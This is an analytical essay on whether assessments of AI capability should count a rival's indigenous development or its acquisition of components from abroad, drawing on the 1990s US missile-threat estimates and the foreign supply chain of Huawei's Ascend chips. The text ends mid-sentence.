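# Indigenous development or diffusion of components: what assessments of AI capability should assume

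## What an assessment has to decide, and what AI capability is made of

An assessment of AI capability is an estimate of what a state, company or other group can do with AI now and what it will be able to do by a later date. Governments use these estimates to plan defences, decide which technology to withhold from a rival, and judge whether withholding it has worked. Before making an estimate, analysts have to decide whether to count only what the rival can build itself or also what it can obtain from others.

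The two answers can be years apart. A country that cannot yet make a competitive AI chip may be far from training a leading model on its own hardware but close to training one on someone else's. Policy depends on the answers too, and a government can easily be right about one and wrong about the other. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, identifies five assumptions behind US AI policy at the time. One was about building: that chip controls would throttle China's own chip production. Another was about obtaining: that the United States could stop rivals from free-riding on its expensive models.

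*Indigenous development* means building a capability with a country's own designs, factories, data and people. *Diffusion of components* means gaining a capability by obtaining parts of it from abroad, legally or not. A component is any input a country can obtain separately, and a route is one way of obtaining it, such as domestic production, licensed import, smuggling or rental. Most programmes mix routes. When Americans debated this same choice for ballistic missiles in the 1990s, one witness, in testimony published by Iran Watch, even denied that any country had a truly indigenous missile programme.

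A *threat model* is an explicit account of who could gain a harmful capability, by what route, how soon and with what warning. *Warning time* is the interval from when someone detects that a capability is coming to when it is ready for use. It is nearly always shorter than the programme itself, because programmes are rarely detected when they begin. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998), from a panel that the US Congress set up to assess missile threats, adds that the signs must be clear and early enough for a government to act on them. Diffusion tends to make such signs harder to get, because a download may take an afternoon, whereas a chip factory takes years to build and satellites can photograph it.

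### The components

Making an AI model and using one are very different jobs. *Training* produces the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model's predictions are good. This takes a large number of chips, which process a vast body of text and other data, often for months. *Running* the model means using the finished weights to compute an answer. One server can do that for a few users, but serving millions of people takes data centres.

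A model is closed-weight if its developer keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access to the model's answers, and open-weight if the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies.

An estimate should distinguish between components that people can copy from one country to another at no cost, components they have to ship, and components they have to learn.

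**Chipmaking tools** need skilled maintenance after they are delivered. The critical ones are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. When the United States tightened its controls in October 2022, American toolmakers had to pull their service engineers out of China's advanced production lines. Goujon and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, Dutch and Japanese competitors could leave their non-American staff in place. Those firms argued that if they left too, Chinese engineers who had trained on the machines would quickly replace them. If they are right, a country can import a tool and, some years later, be able to maintain it with its own engineers.

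**Logic chips** do the arithmetic. They must also be shipped, but they are small and expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chip sales, used totals from Nvidia's chief executive to calculate an average price of about $25,000 for Nvidia's Hopper generation. A few hundred of these chips are worth several million dollars, which largely explains *diversion*, the sending of controlled chips to a buyer or country other than the declared one. Chips are also of little use without software that developers know. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China, developers have written most AI models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's alternative was still immature in 2025. Huawei's chips crashed at random, and developers hesitated to move their models over. So a country that replaces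 imported chips with its own has some learning to do, even when the new chips' specifications look adequate.

Because AI chips differ widely in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak throughput in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e.

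The unit is convenient but can mislead. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes two hypothetical countries with the same total of computing operations. One has about 7 million mostly weak chips, and the other has less than a quarter as many, but strong ones. Only the country with the strong chips can train the next generation of models, because weak chips do worse on numerical precision, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between them. The totals are also estimates. Epoch AI's revenue model gave 2.54 million Nvidia Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million implied by Nvidia's own statement. Estimates with that margin are accurate enough to compare large countries, but not to establish whether a particular laboratory has the chips for a particular training run.

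**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the logic chip and feeds it data. Few firms can make it, and it has to be shipped, either loose or already mounted in a finished product. Nvidia's product range shows how important HBM is, since the H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An estimate should count HBM separately because a country with plenty of logic chips but no HBM cannot turn them into competitive AI chips. In 2025, MERICS listed HBM among the things that Chinese designers could not yet source at home.

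Governments can try to stop any of these goods at the border, usually by requiring an *export licence*, an official permission to send controlled goods to a particular buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, decides on licences for American AI chips. How BIS reviews applications matters as much as whether it requires a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if certain conditions are met. An analyst who had assumed that China could not import these chips under licence now had to estimate how many applications officials would approve.

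With **rented compute**, a firm in one country pays for time on chips in another and sends its work over a network, so no chips are delivered to it. (*Compute* is the processing power that trains and runs models, and renting it this way is called *remote access*.) Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on who receives the chips, and a firm that only rents time on them receives none. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. An estimate needs both figures, and it also needs to allow for the chips' owner cutting off a renter's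 access, which nobody can do to chips already in the rival's own building.

**Weights** can be copied at no cost. The recipient needs hardware to run them, but no factory or training run. It gets one model, with the abilities that model had when it was copied. MERICS points out that developers can build on an open-weight model but cannot recreate it, because the training code and data usually stay with the maker. Downloading a model is therefore weak evidence that a country could produce the next one.

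**Model outputs** are the answers a model gives its users. Anyone with access can collect them for little more than the price of using the service. Training another model on them, called *distillation*, can transfer some of a closed model's skill without transferring its weights. Distillation still requires chips and a competent team, so outputs reduce the work of training but don't replace it.

**Methods and people** are the last component and the hardest to count. Much of the basic research on language models appeared in public papers and code, and the leading programming frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are open source, which puts them beyond export controls for now. All of this is free to copy. But people learn to keep thousands of chips working through a two-month training run mostly by doing it, not by reading about it. A country acquires such people by hiring them, attracting them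 back from abroad, or letting its own engineers learn from a few failed attempts.

### The earliest date

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, describes a method called acquisition path analysis (IAEA 2014). Analysts list the technically plausible paths by which a state could get material for a weapon, break each path into steps, and set objectives for detecting the steps. In one example, a state diverts uranium from a declared conversion plant, makes it into targets at a hidden site, irradiates the targets in a declared research reactor, and then separates the plutonium in secret. Two of those four steps use facilities that the state has declared. Analysts do not judge whether the state intends to take any of these steps.

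*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, turns the method into a graph. Its points are forms of material, and its links are the processes that lead from one form to the next: diversion, undeclared import, misuse of an existing plant, or clandestine production. Experts grade each link for difficulty, time and cost, and software then finds and ranks every path. The researchers remove a link when the state plainly lacks the means (a country without an enrichment plant cannot misuse one), but they keep unattractive paths because a state that knows inspectors are watching the easy path may prefer another.

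The analogy has limits. Nuclear paths all end in a physical material that inspectors can weigh, and model weights are a file. Still, the reasoning carries over, and for the date of an AI capability it fits on one line:

**T = min { t(r) : r ∈ F }**

Here F is the set of feasible combinations of routes for a given actor and capability. Each r is one such combination, for instance domestically made chips, smuggled chips and published methods. The date t(r) is when that combination delivers the capability, which is the date the last necessary component arrives plus the time needed to put everything to work. T is the earliest of these dates.

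Leaving a route out of F can only make T later or leave it unchanged, because removing items from a list never lowers its minimum. Errors from omission therefore don't cancel out. If ten analysts each forget a different route, averaging their estimates won't correct the error, because no omission makes an estimate too early. An omission changes the date only when it leaves out the fastest route, which is the one a rival has most reason to use and to hide.

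When a government uses a control to close the fastest route to an AI capability, it delays the capability only until the date the next-fastest route would produce it. The value of the control is the length of that delay.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and count a route as open when it is too slow, too small, or unusable without skill that the rival lacks. Epoch AI gives an example of a route that is too small. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply that year, and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. The smuggled and domestic memory together would match Nvidia's supply, but Huawei would get only a ninth as much compute from it. Lack of skill can limit a route too, because a lithography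 machine will produce very few chips if nobody on site can service it.

This mistake makes the estimate too early. Because the estimate is the earliest date among all the routes, one imaginary fast route is enough to set it. Uncertainty also makes the estimate too early. If an analyst guesses dates for a dozen routes, and each guess is as likely to be early as late, the earliest guess will probably be too early. An analyst with a long list of routes therefore needs to check how much each one can deliver by what date, and what the receiver must already know how to do.

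### The same question for three actors

The result of an assessment depends heavily on who the actor is and what it wants to do. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model at today's frontier takes the equivalent of 300,000 H100 GPUs at one site for half a year, plus a team that has done large training runs before, while running an existing open-weight model takes one server.

A large state has the team but still has to collect the chips. Its factories add 60,000 H100e a year, and licensed and smuggled imports add another 40,000. With home production alone, it needs 5.5 years: five to collect the chips and half a year to train. With imports, it needs 3.5 years. The state's companies also rent 100,000 H100e abroad, but those chips are scattered over several countries and cannot join the machines at home in a single training run. The better estimate is therefore still 3.5 years, not the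 2.5 an analyst would get by counting the rented chips. All three estimates assume that the number of chips required to reach the frontier stays fixed. If it grows by 100,000 H100e a year, as fast as the state's stock, the state never reaches the frontier.

A small state that has no chip factories or experienced team and imports 5,000 H100e a year would need sixty years to collect enough chips for a frontier training run. For practical purposes it will not train a frontier model, so a detailed study of its chip industry would be wasted effort. It can still run an existing model within weeks of buying a server.

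If a group only downloads models, the date it gains a capability depends almost entirely on other people's decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier. If a closed model acquires some harmful skill in January, the group may well have it by the autumn. Its version may be more dangerous than the one the developer released, because users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. The group needs no factory that an analyst could photograph and makes almost no purchases that an analyst could notice. An analyst who wants warning therefore has to watch the closed models, which gives several months' notice at most.

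## The missile estimates of 1995 and 1998

In the 1990s the US government wanted to know when North Korea, Iran or Iraq might have a missile that could reach American cities. All three already had shorter-range missiles, most of them descended from the Soviet Scud. An *intercontinental ballistic missile* (ICBM) flies more than 5,500 km and is much harder to build. One official group thought in 1995 that a new ICBM threat was at least 15 years away, but another thought in 1998 that a determined country could pose one within about five years. Much of the difference came from how each group treated help from abroad.

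### The 1995 estimate

The longer forecast came from the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), a National Intelligence Estimate, which is a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies. The government released a redacted text in 2024. The analysts looked at 18 countries and left out Russia, China, France and Britain. They concluded that no other country would "develop or otherwise acquire" a ballistic missile that could threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states by 2010. They also expected to detect any home-grown programme many years before deployment.

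The words "otherwise acquire" meant that the forecast covered buying a missile as well as building one. But the analysts didn't expect anyone to sell an ICBM. Every country that had ICBMs had agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among suppliers to restrict missile exports, and a seller also had to worry that the buyer might one day use the missile against it. The analysts did expect some parts and know-how to leak. They wrote that foreign assistance was a "wild card" that could sometimes let a country solve difficult problems quickly, which made timelines hard to predict. Their forecast still assumed that countries would receive little of it.

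In one place they did compare building with buying. A country that developed its own guidance system might need ten years or more, but a determined buyer could probably get one within five. This made no difference to the overall forecast, because most of the analysts thought that engines and airframes were the real obstacle, and guidance is no use without an engine. (Some analysts disagreed and thought guidance was the harder problem.)

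The text also had caveats that the headline lacked. North Korea might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km as early as 2010 if its programme was more aggressive and progressed faster than the analysts thought possible, and substantial foreign help would make this more likely. Another North Korean missile, the Taepo Dong 2, might be able to hit parts of Alaska and the far west of Hawaii by 2000. The headline left this out because it covered only the 48 contiguous states. GAO, Congress's auditor, complained in *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) that the agencies had stated their main judgement with a total certainty that their own caveats didn't support.

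Some members of Congress went further and suspected that the analysts had played down the threat for political reasons. Congress ordered a review, chaired by Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA. His panel's report, the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), cleared the analysts of political bias but harshly criticized almost everything else about the estimate, including its haste, thin analysis and narrow scope. Yet the panel agreed with the estimate's conclusion and thought the evidence for it was even stronger than the estimate had shown.

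One of the panel's reasons was that China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher, though both had far more resources than North Korea. Another was that even if a country smuggled in the hardware and hired foreign engineers, it would need a long time to make everything work together. It would also have to test the result, since no country had ever developed a multi-stage long-range missile without flight tests, and virtually every test programme had lasted several years.

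The people who defended the 1995 judgement had allowed for foreign help and still thought that putting a missile together would take until after 2010. Their argument is much better than the phrase "wild card" suggests.

The panel's historical comparison is weaker, by its own reasoning. It criticised the analysts for barely asking what each government wanted a missile for, when a crude terror weapon requires much less than a militarily useful one. A country that would settle for a crude missile might not need the 20 years that China took. The panel also thought the analysts had been too quick to dismiss other routes, such as buying a complete missile or launching a Scud from a cargo ship. It wanted a standing red team of inventive technical people to find ways other countries could threaten the United States before 2010.

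### How the Rumsfeld Commission worked

The Rumsfeld Commission, whose nine members were led by the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, reported in July 1998. It unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. The commission also answered the 1995 estimate directly: "Foreign assistance is not a wild card. It is a fact." Russia was helping Iran, China had sold complete missiles to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, and North Korea's No Dong missile had appeared in Pakistan under the name Ghauri.

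The timing mattered because the missile defence that the United States was considering would take time to deploy. According to Cerniello's *Rumsfeld Panel Releases Report on Missile Threat to U.S.*, the Clinton administration planned to keep a national missile defence about three years from deployment until a threat justified building it. If a country's five-year missile programme went unnoticed for the first three years, Washington would have only two years' warning, about a year less than it needed to deploy the defence.

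Garwin (1998) explained in *What we did* that he and his fellow commissioners first asked what a country would need in the 1990s to acquire long-range missiles. They then asked which facts supported or contradicted the idea that the country had a programme to do so, rather than collecting all the facts first and then asking what they meant.

For each country, they set out what the United States knew, and then what it didn't know, about the country's domestic industry, its efforts to get foreign technology, and the pace of its programme. They then asked whether the country could use the open market, the black market and espionage to get what it lacked, while leaving as little time as possible between discovery and deployment.

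To fill the gaps, the commissioners counted a missile programme's inputs, which appear earlier than outputs such as flight tests and production rates, as well as the outputs themselves. Inputs include the foreign experts a country hires, the technology it tries to buy, the speed at which it builds facilities above and below ground, and the extra money and time it spends on hiding them. The commissioners also compared the histories of the North Korean, Iranian, Iraqi and Pakistani programmes to see how much each had helped the others and how fast a determined country could progress.

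The commissioners then asked how much each country still had to do before the first flight of a long-range missile, rather than measuring how far it had come from a known starting point, as was usual. They also asked whether the country had obtained the means to solve its remaining problems. They considered several paths for each country, including tests on another country's territory, launches from ships, and the purchase of a finished missile.

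They defended this partly on the grounds that assessments confined to what was known had lagged the real programmes by two to eight years and had missed some entirely. The public summary doesn't list the cases behind this figure, so outsiders can't check it, but it does give the No Dong as an example of a late estimate. North Korea apparently tested that missile once, in 1993, and deployed it long before the US government noticed. American analysts had expected a regular series of tests, because the United States and the Soviet Union had tested their own missiles that way.

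This method can lead analysts to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, because they start from a hypothesis and assume that the rival is hiding things. They need to decide in advance what would change their minds.

### The objections and the August launch

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers, did not accept the commission's view. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* (1999) quotes a letter of 24 August 1998 from their chairman, General Hugh Shelton. He was confident that the agencies could give enough warning if a hostile state developed an ICBM indigenously. He thought such a state was unlikely to get one quickly, through foreign help and a high-risk programme, without the agencies noticing.

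Rumsfeld replied a month later that he would agree about indigenous programmes if there were any. He and Shelton were partly discussing different things, since Shelton's confidence applied to a kind of programme that Rumsfeld thought did not exist. They actually disagreed about how likely a fast, hidden programme with foreign help was, and neither gave a probability.

Robert Walpole, the CIA's missile specialist, said the agencies could give five years' warning before deployment unless the country already had its own space rocket or bought an ICBM, a space rocket or a complete factory. He thought such sales unlikely under Russian and Chinese policies at the time. He also objected to the commission's view of Iran. Iran's Shahab 3, a version of the No Dong, had flown several years after the North Korean original, even with foreign help. If Iran needed years to copy a medium-range missile, it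 would probably need many more to develop an ICBM. This is probably the best argument anyone made against the five-year figure, and it used the same kind of comparison between programmes as the commissioners had.

A week after Shelton's letter, on 31 August, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1 and tried to put a satellite into orbit. The Americans had expected a launch, but they thought the rocket had two stages when it had three. The third stage failed, but the stages separated successfully, so North Korea had managed part of the integration that Gates's panel had expected to be slow. Rumsfeld (1998), in *Prepared Statement by Donald Rumsfeld Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing*, took the launch as support for the commission. But the commissioners, despite their broader method, had also missed the third stage, and Rumsfeld admitted that nobody, including them, had anticipated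 such a flight.

### What the agencies changed

In its 1999 estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, the U.S. Intelligence Community now expected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably from Iran, and possibly from Iraq. Earlier estimates gave the year when a country would deploy a missile, but this one gave the year of the first flight test. The agencies said this change alone brought the projected threat forward by a few years.

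Cirincione, an arms control analyst, told a Senate committee that the new findings owed more to these lowered criteria than to any major change in long-range missiles. His complaint is at least partly fair, because a reader comparing the dates in the two estimates would have seen the threat getting closer even if no missile program had advanced in between.

In another respect the 1999 estimate was a clear improvement. For Iraq, the agencies gave separate dates for separate routes:

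| What Iraq obtains | When it could test an ICBM |
|---|---|
| A complete Taepo Dong 2 from North Korea | Within months of the purchase |
| Taepo Dong engines | About 2005 |
| No missile or engines, so it develops the system domestically | About 2010 |

Estimating a separate timeline for each kind of foreign help is far more useful than treating such help as a wild card, because a government can then see which sale to prevent and roughly how much time that would gain. For example, stopping the sale of a complete missile would delay Iraq by about five years if it could still get the engines, and by about ten if it could not.

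The agencies also assessed the accuracy of their 1994 forecast about North Korea. They had been about right on when the country would have a rocket with intercontinental range, but they had predicted the wrong rocket and expected flight tests to begin years too early.

### The record since then

North Korea first flew the Taepo Dong 2 in July 2006, and it failed within a minute. The 15-year period covered by the 1995 estimate ended in November 2010, when no new country was known to have a missile that could hit the contiguous 48 states. North Korea first flew missiles with ICBM range in July 2017, nineteen years after the commission reported. Rocket specialists have disagreed about whether their engine came from abroad.

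Iran had still not flown an ICBM by May 2025, when the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it could have a militarily viable one by 2035 if it decided to build it. In 1998, the commission had estimated that Iran could have an ICBM within five years of such a decision.

The commission was much more accurate about shorter-range missiles. Pakistan and Iran got versions of the No Dong with foreign help, as the commission had described, and Pakistan's came as a surprise. The commission probably did better here because North Korea was willing to sell No Dongs, whereas, as the 1995 analysts had predicted, nobody would sell an ICBM.

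### Can the five-year claim be wrong?

Thielmann, who had recently retired from the State Department's intelligence bureau, where he ran the office that covered weapons proliferation, reviewed the commission's record in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* in 2003. Since the commission's report, no emerging missile power had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. He concluded that the commission had been wrong about what these countries intended, how fast they could progress, or both.

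A defender of the commission can easily answer that the five years begin with a decision to build the missile, and that a country with no missile after five years may not have made that decision. Garwin had already written that the commissioners were judging capacity, not predicting that a threat would emerge. In his account, these countries could build the missiles if they made them a high enough priority, funded them fully and made good use of foreign help. A defender can explain almost any delay by saying that one of those conditions was not met. North Korea, for instance, announced a halt to missile flight tests in September 1999, so a defender can attribute its delay to politics.

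The commissioners had also said that Washington might not learn for years that a country had decided to build an ICBM, so outsiders couldn't tell when the five years began. If the claim is only that a country could have an ICBM within five years of deciding to build one, the absence of an ICBM can never refute it.

The commissioners also wrote that North Korea and Iran each placed a high priority on threatening US territory and were "even now" pursuing the missiles to do it. If both countries had decided to build them by 1998, the five years were over by 2003. Thielmann's criticism is valid against the two claims combined. The failure in 2006 suggests that the commissioners also overestimated how fast North Korea could develop a missile, because it had been working on that one since at least 1995. This is weak evidence, though, because first flights often fail and North Korea had missed practice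 during the halt in testing.

A government that has to decide what to spend on defence needs the chance that the missile will exist by a certain date. In simplified form, for a decision that a country has either already made or will not make:

**P(missile within five years) = P(the country has decided) × P(it succeeds within five years, if it has decided)**

The five-year claim is only about the last term. Suppose this term is 60%. The chance of a missile within five years is then 54% if the probability that the country has decided is 90%, and 6% if that probability is 10%. The commission's claim is compatible with either result. To make such a claim testable, analysts have to put a probability on the decision, or count the years from an event they can observe, such as the first ground test of a large enough engine.

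The 1995 judgement had a fixed date, so it could be checked, and it turned out to be correct. That doesn't show the analysts had good grounds for the certainty they expressed.

### Building alone and copying

Rumsfeld thought that truly indigenous missile programmes did not exist, but the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs, has a very different history. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls can reach. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently. He thinks technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s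 and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools came to exceed what a centrifuge requires. Running a research programme remained hard, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at it.

The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, however, lists Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as the main countries of concern, and says that none of them had the indigenous ability to make centrifuges, so they turned to illicit and questionable purchases abroad. Kemp's independent developers include industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, so we can't infer from his count how quickly a poorer and more isolated state could make centrifuges alone.

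An early secret study for the US Atomic Energy Commission suggests how both accounts could be right. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reports that the contractor, Union Carbide, thought even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly. If so, a country that is willing to wait may not need foreign help.

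Kemp concludes that technology controls cannot last forever and that governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. The Rumsfeld Commission was nearly as pessimistic about controls, but for the opposite reason, that technology leaks. It thought governments could only slow such transfers and make them more costly. Slowing them can still matter a great deal. The commissioners had estimated ten years for Iraq, assuming that UN sanctions and inspections would continue. In October 1998, when this looked unlikely, Rumsfeld cut the estimate to five. By his own estimate, then, the sanctions and inspections had added about five years.

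Copying can also be harder than it looks. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it was a century ago. Imperial Germany matched British battleships before the First World War, but China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite espionage and easy access to global markets. Much of an aircraft maker's knowledge lies in its engineers' experience and the way they work together, which a spy can't steal by copying files. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the argument in the same journal later that year. Two cases are not much support for a general rule, and a country that only wants a usable fighter doesn't have to match the best American one.

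This last point also helps explain why Kemp and the Gillis reach such different conclusions. A 1960s centrifuge gets easier to build as everyone's tools improve, but a country trying to match the world's best fighter has to catch up with a leader that is still improving its own.

### From missiles to AI

In AI, a country can aim to match what the best model could do two years ago, which gets easier as chips and methods improve, or to match today's best model, which requires catching up with a developer that is still advancing. Analysts estimating how far behind a country is need to specify which target they mean, just as Gates's panel wanted the missile analysts to ask whether a country needed an accurate missile or only a frightening one.

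Someone who copies a model's weights has a finished product, while someone who steals a missile blueprint still has to find the materials, make the parts and test the result. Copying weights requires no long period of integration and no test flight that a satellite could detect. The closest missile equivalent is Iraq buying a complete Taepo Dong 2 from North Korea, except that North Korea would have given up the missile, whereas the original holder of the weights still has them after they are copied.

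Quantity matters far more for chips than it did for missiles. The Rumsfeld Commission's case depended on a country being able to threaten the United States with just a few crude missiles, so a single sale might have been enough. A few smuggled chips cannot train a frontier model, and getting hundreds of thousands of chips to work together raises the integration problem that Gates's panel emphasised. Knowing that foreign help exists is almost enough for an assessment when that help is published weights, but an analyst with proof of chip smuggling still needs to find out how many chips arrive each year and how many the country can make itself.

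## Huawei's Ascend chips and their foreign parts

Huawei, best known abroad for phones and telecoms equipment, also designs AI chips under the name Ascend. People who argue that China can do without Nvidia usually mention these chips first. The best Ascend of 2025 was the 910C, and TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took several of them apart. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), the firm found logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's biggest contract chipmaker, and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. (A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. An AI chip is a package of several dies wired together.)

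A count of Huawei's 910C chips in 2025 was partly a count of the foreign parts the company had collected. To forecast how many chips Huawei can make later, an analyst has to find out where each part comes from and whether anyone in China can supply it.

### Where the parts come from

Huawei designs the Ascend chips itself. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by a Washington think tank, Huawei already had a 7-nanometre AI chip planned for production at TSMC when the United States cut off its access to the manufacturer in 2020. (The nanometre figure names a manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.) The Ascend 910C puts two dies of an earlier chip, the 910B, into one package. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that the 910C had about 60% of the performance of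 an Nvidia H100 when running models, and that Ascend chips were unattractive for training them.

Huawei got its dies from TSMC anyway, by ordering through intermediaries. The Japan Times (2025) reported that US officials were investigating a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, because it matched one inside the 910B. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number above 2.9 million. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation told reporters it could be as high as 3 million, according to Taiwan News. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 1 million to 1.5 million 910Cs, before losses in packaging.

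SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the rest of the dies. Its *yield*, the share of dies that work, was poor. CSIS estimated in early 2025 that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, and a source said that about 16 were fully functional. The Financial Times had reported a yield of 40%, but CSIS's sources insisted that it was 20%. CSIS suggested that the higher figure might include dies that worked with reduced performance.

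SMIC makes these dies on imported machines. It had enough lithography equipment from ASML, the Dutch market leader, to process 85,000 wafers a month at two plants, but it lacked American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers on a wafer. CSIS's sources said that SMIC got them from three other Chinese plants, one of them Huawei's. The operators of two of these plants had told their American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chip. With these tools, SMIC expected to process 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025.

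Patel and colleagues point out that Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi still legally buy their processors from TSMC, which leaves SMIC more capacity for AI chips. They also believe that Huawei uses shell companies to get its server processors and the switches that connect its Ascends from TSMC.

For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, and it shrank each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks the reason was yield. Defects land on a wafer at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one, and the share of good dies falls exponentially with area:

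**yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)**

If SMIC's yield is 20% at the old die size, the same process should yield about 38% at the new one, and more dies fit on each wafer.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been harder to replace. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained about 13 million stacks from abroad, mostly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the US announcement of HBM controls in December 2024 and the date when exporters had to comply. Buyers had more than that month to prepare, because news of the plan had leaked in August.

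Some foreign HBM still reaches China. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes firms in third countries that ship partly assembled modules, which the rules don't treat as finished AI chips. The buyer in China then removes the memory and puts it into a Chinese chip.

The main Chinese supplier is CXMT, founded in Hefei in 2016. Its technology began with Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed many of Qimonda's patents, and its leaders have claimed to hold 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired a former Qimonda vice president, who could tell its engineers which of the old design choices to keep. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. The company is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to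 make HBM.

However, it makes very little HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. In June 2026 it was still struggling to produce HBM3 steadily, a generation its Korean competitors have already moved beyond. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of its memory dies are usable and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of roughly 25%.

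CXMT also has a commercial reason to favor ordinary DRAM over HBM, since ordinary DRAM earns higher margins and gives more than three times as much memory per wafer. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect government pressure to raise the company's HBM production to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028.

The last step is packaging, where China is relatively strong because foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms for decades. Even so, CSIS's sources said only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging.

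### The bottleneck calculation

A chip needs all its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many Huawei can finish:

**output = y × min { D / d , M / m }**

D is the number of usable dies, and d is the number in each chip. M is the number of HBM stacks, m is the number in each chip, and y is the packaging yield. The 910C has two dies, so d is 2. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, and the stockpiled stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, so m is 8. The SemiAnalysis figures also imply about eight stacks per chip, since Patel and colleagues consider 13 million stacks enough for 1.6 million chips.

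Suppose that in 2026 Huawei has about 7 million stacks, plenty of dies and a packaging yield of 70%. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 875,000 chips, of which about 610,000 would survive packaging. (With 6.75 million stacks, which also rounds to 7 million, the result is about 590,000.) This is close to Huawei's own plan, reported by Bloomberg, which RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) gives as 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

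Those chips would need 1.75 million dies. At a 20% yield, SMIC could make that many in a little over two months if it used all 50,000 of its monthly wafers for them. Having another million dies would therefore not increase output, but another million stacks would add about 87,000 chips.

Chinese factories could not supply 7 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million in 2026, which they thought would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Even that range looks high, because at eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 chips before any packaging losses and about 175,000 after losses of 30%. They also estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies that Chinese factories could produce.

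They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would not make even a million Ascends of any kind in 2026. This now looks too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million:

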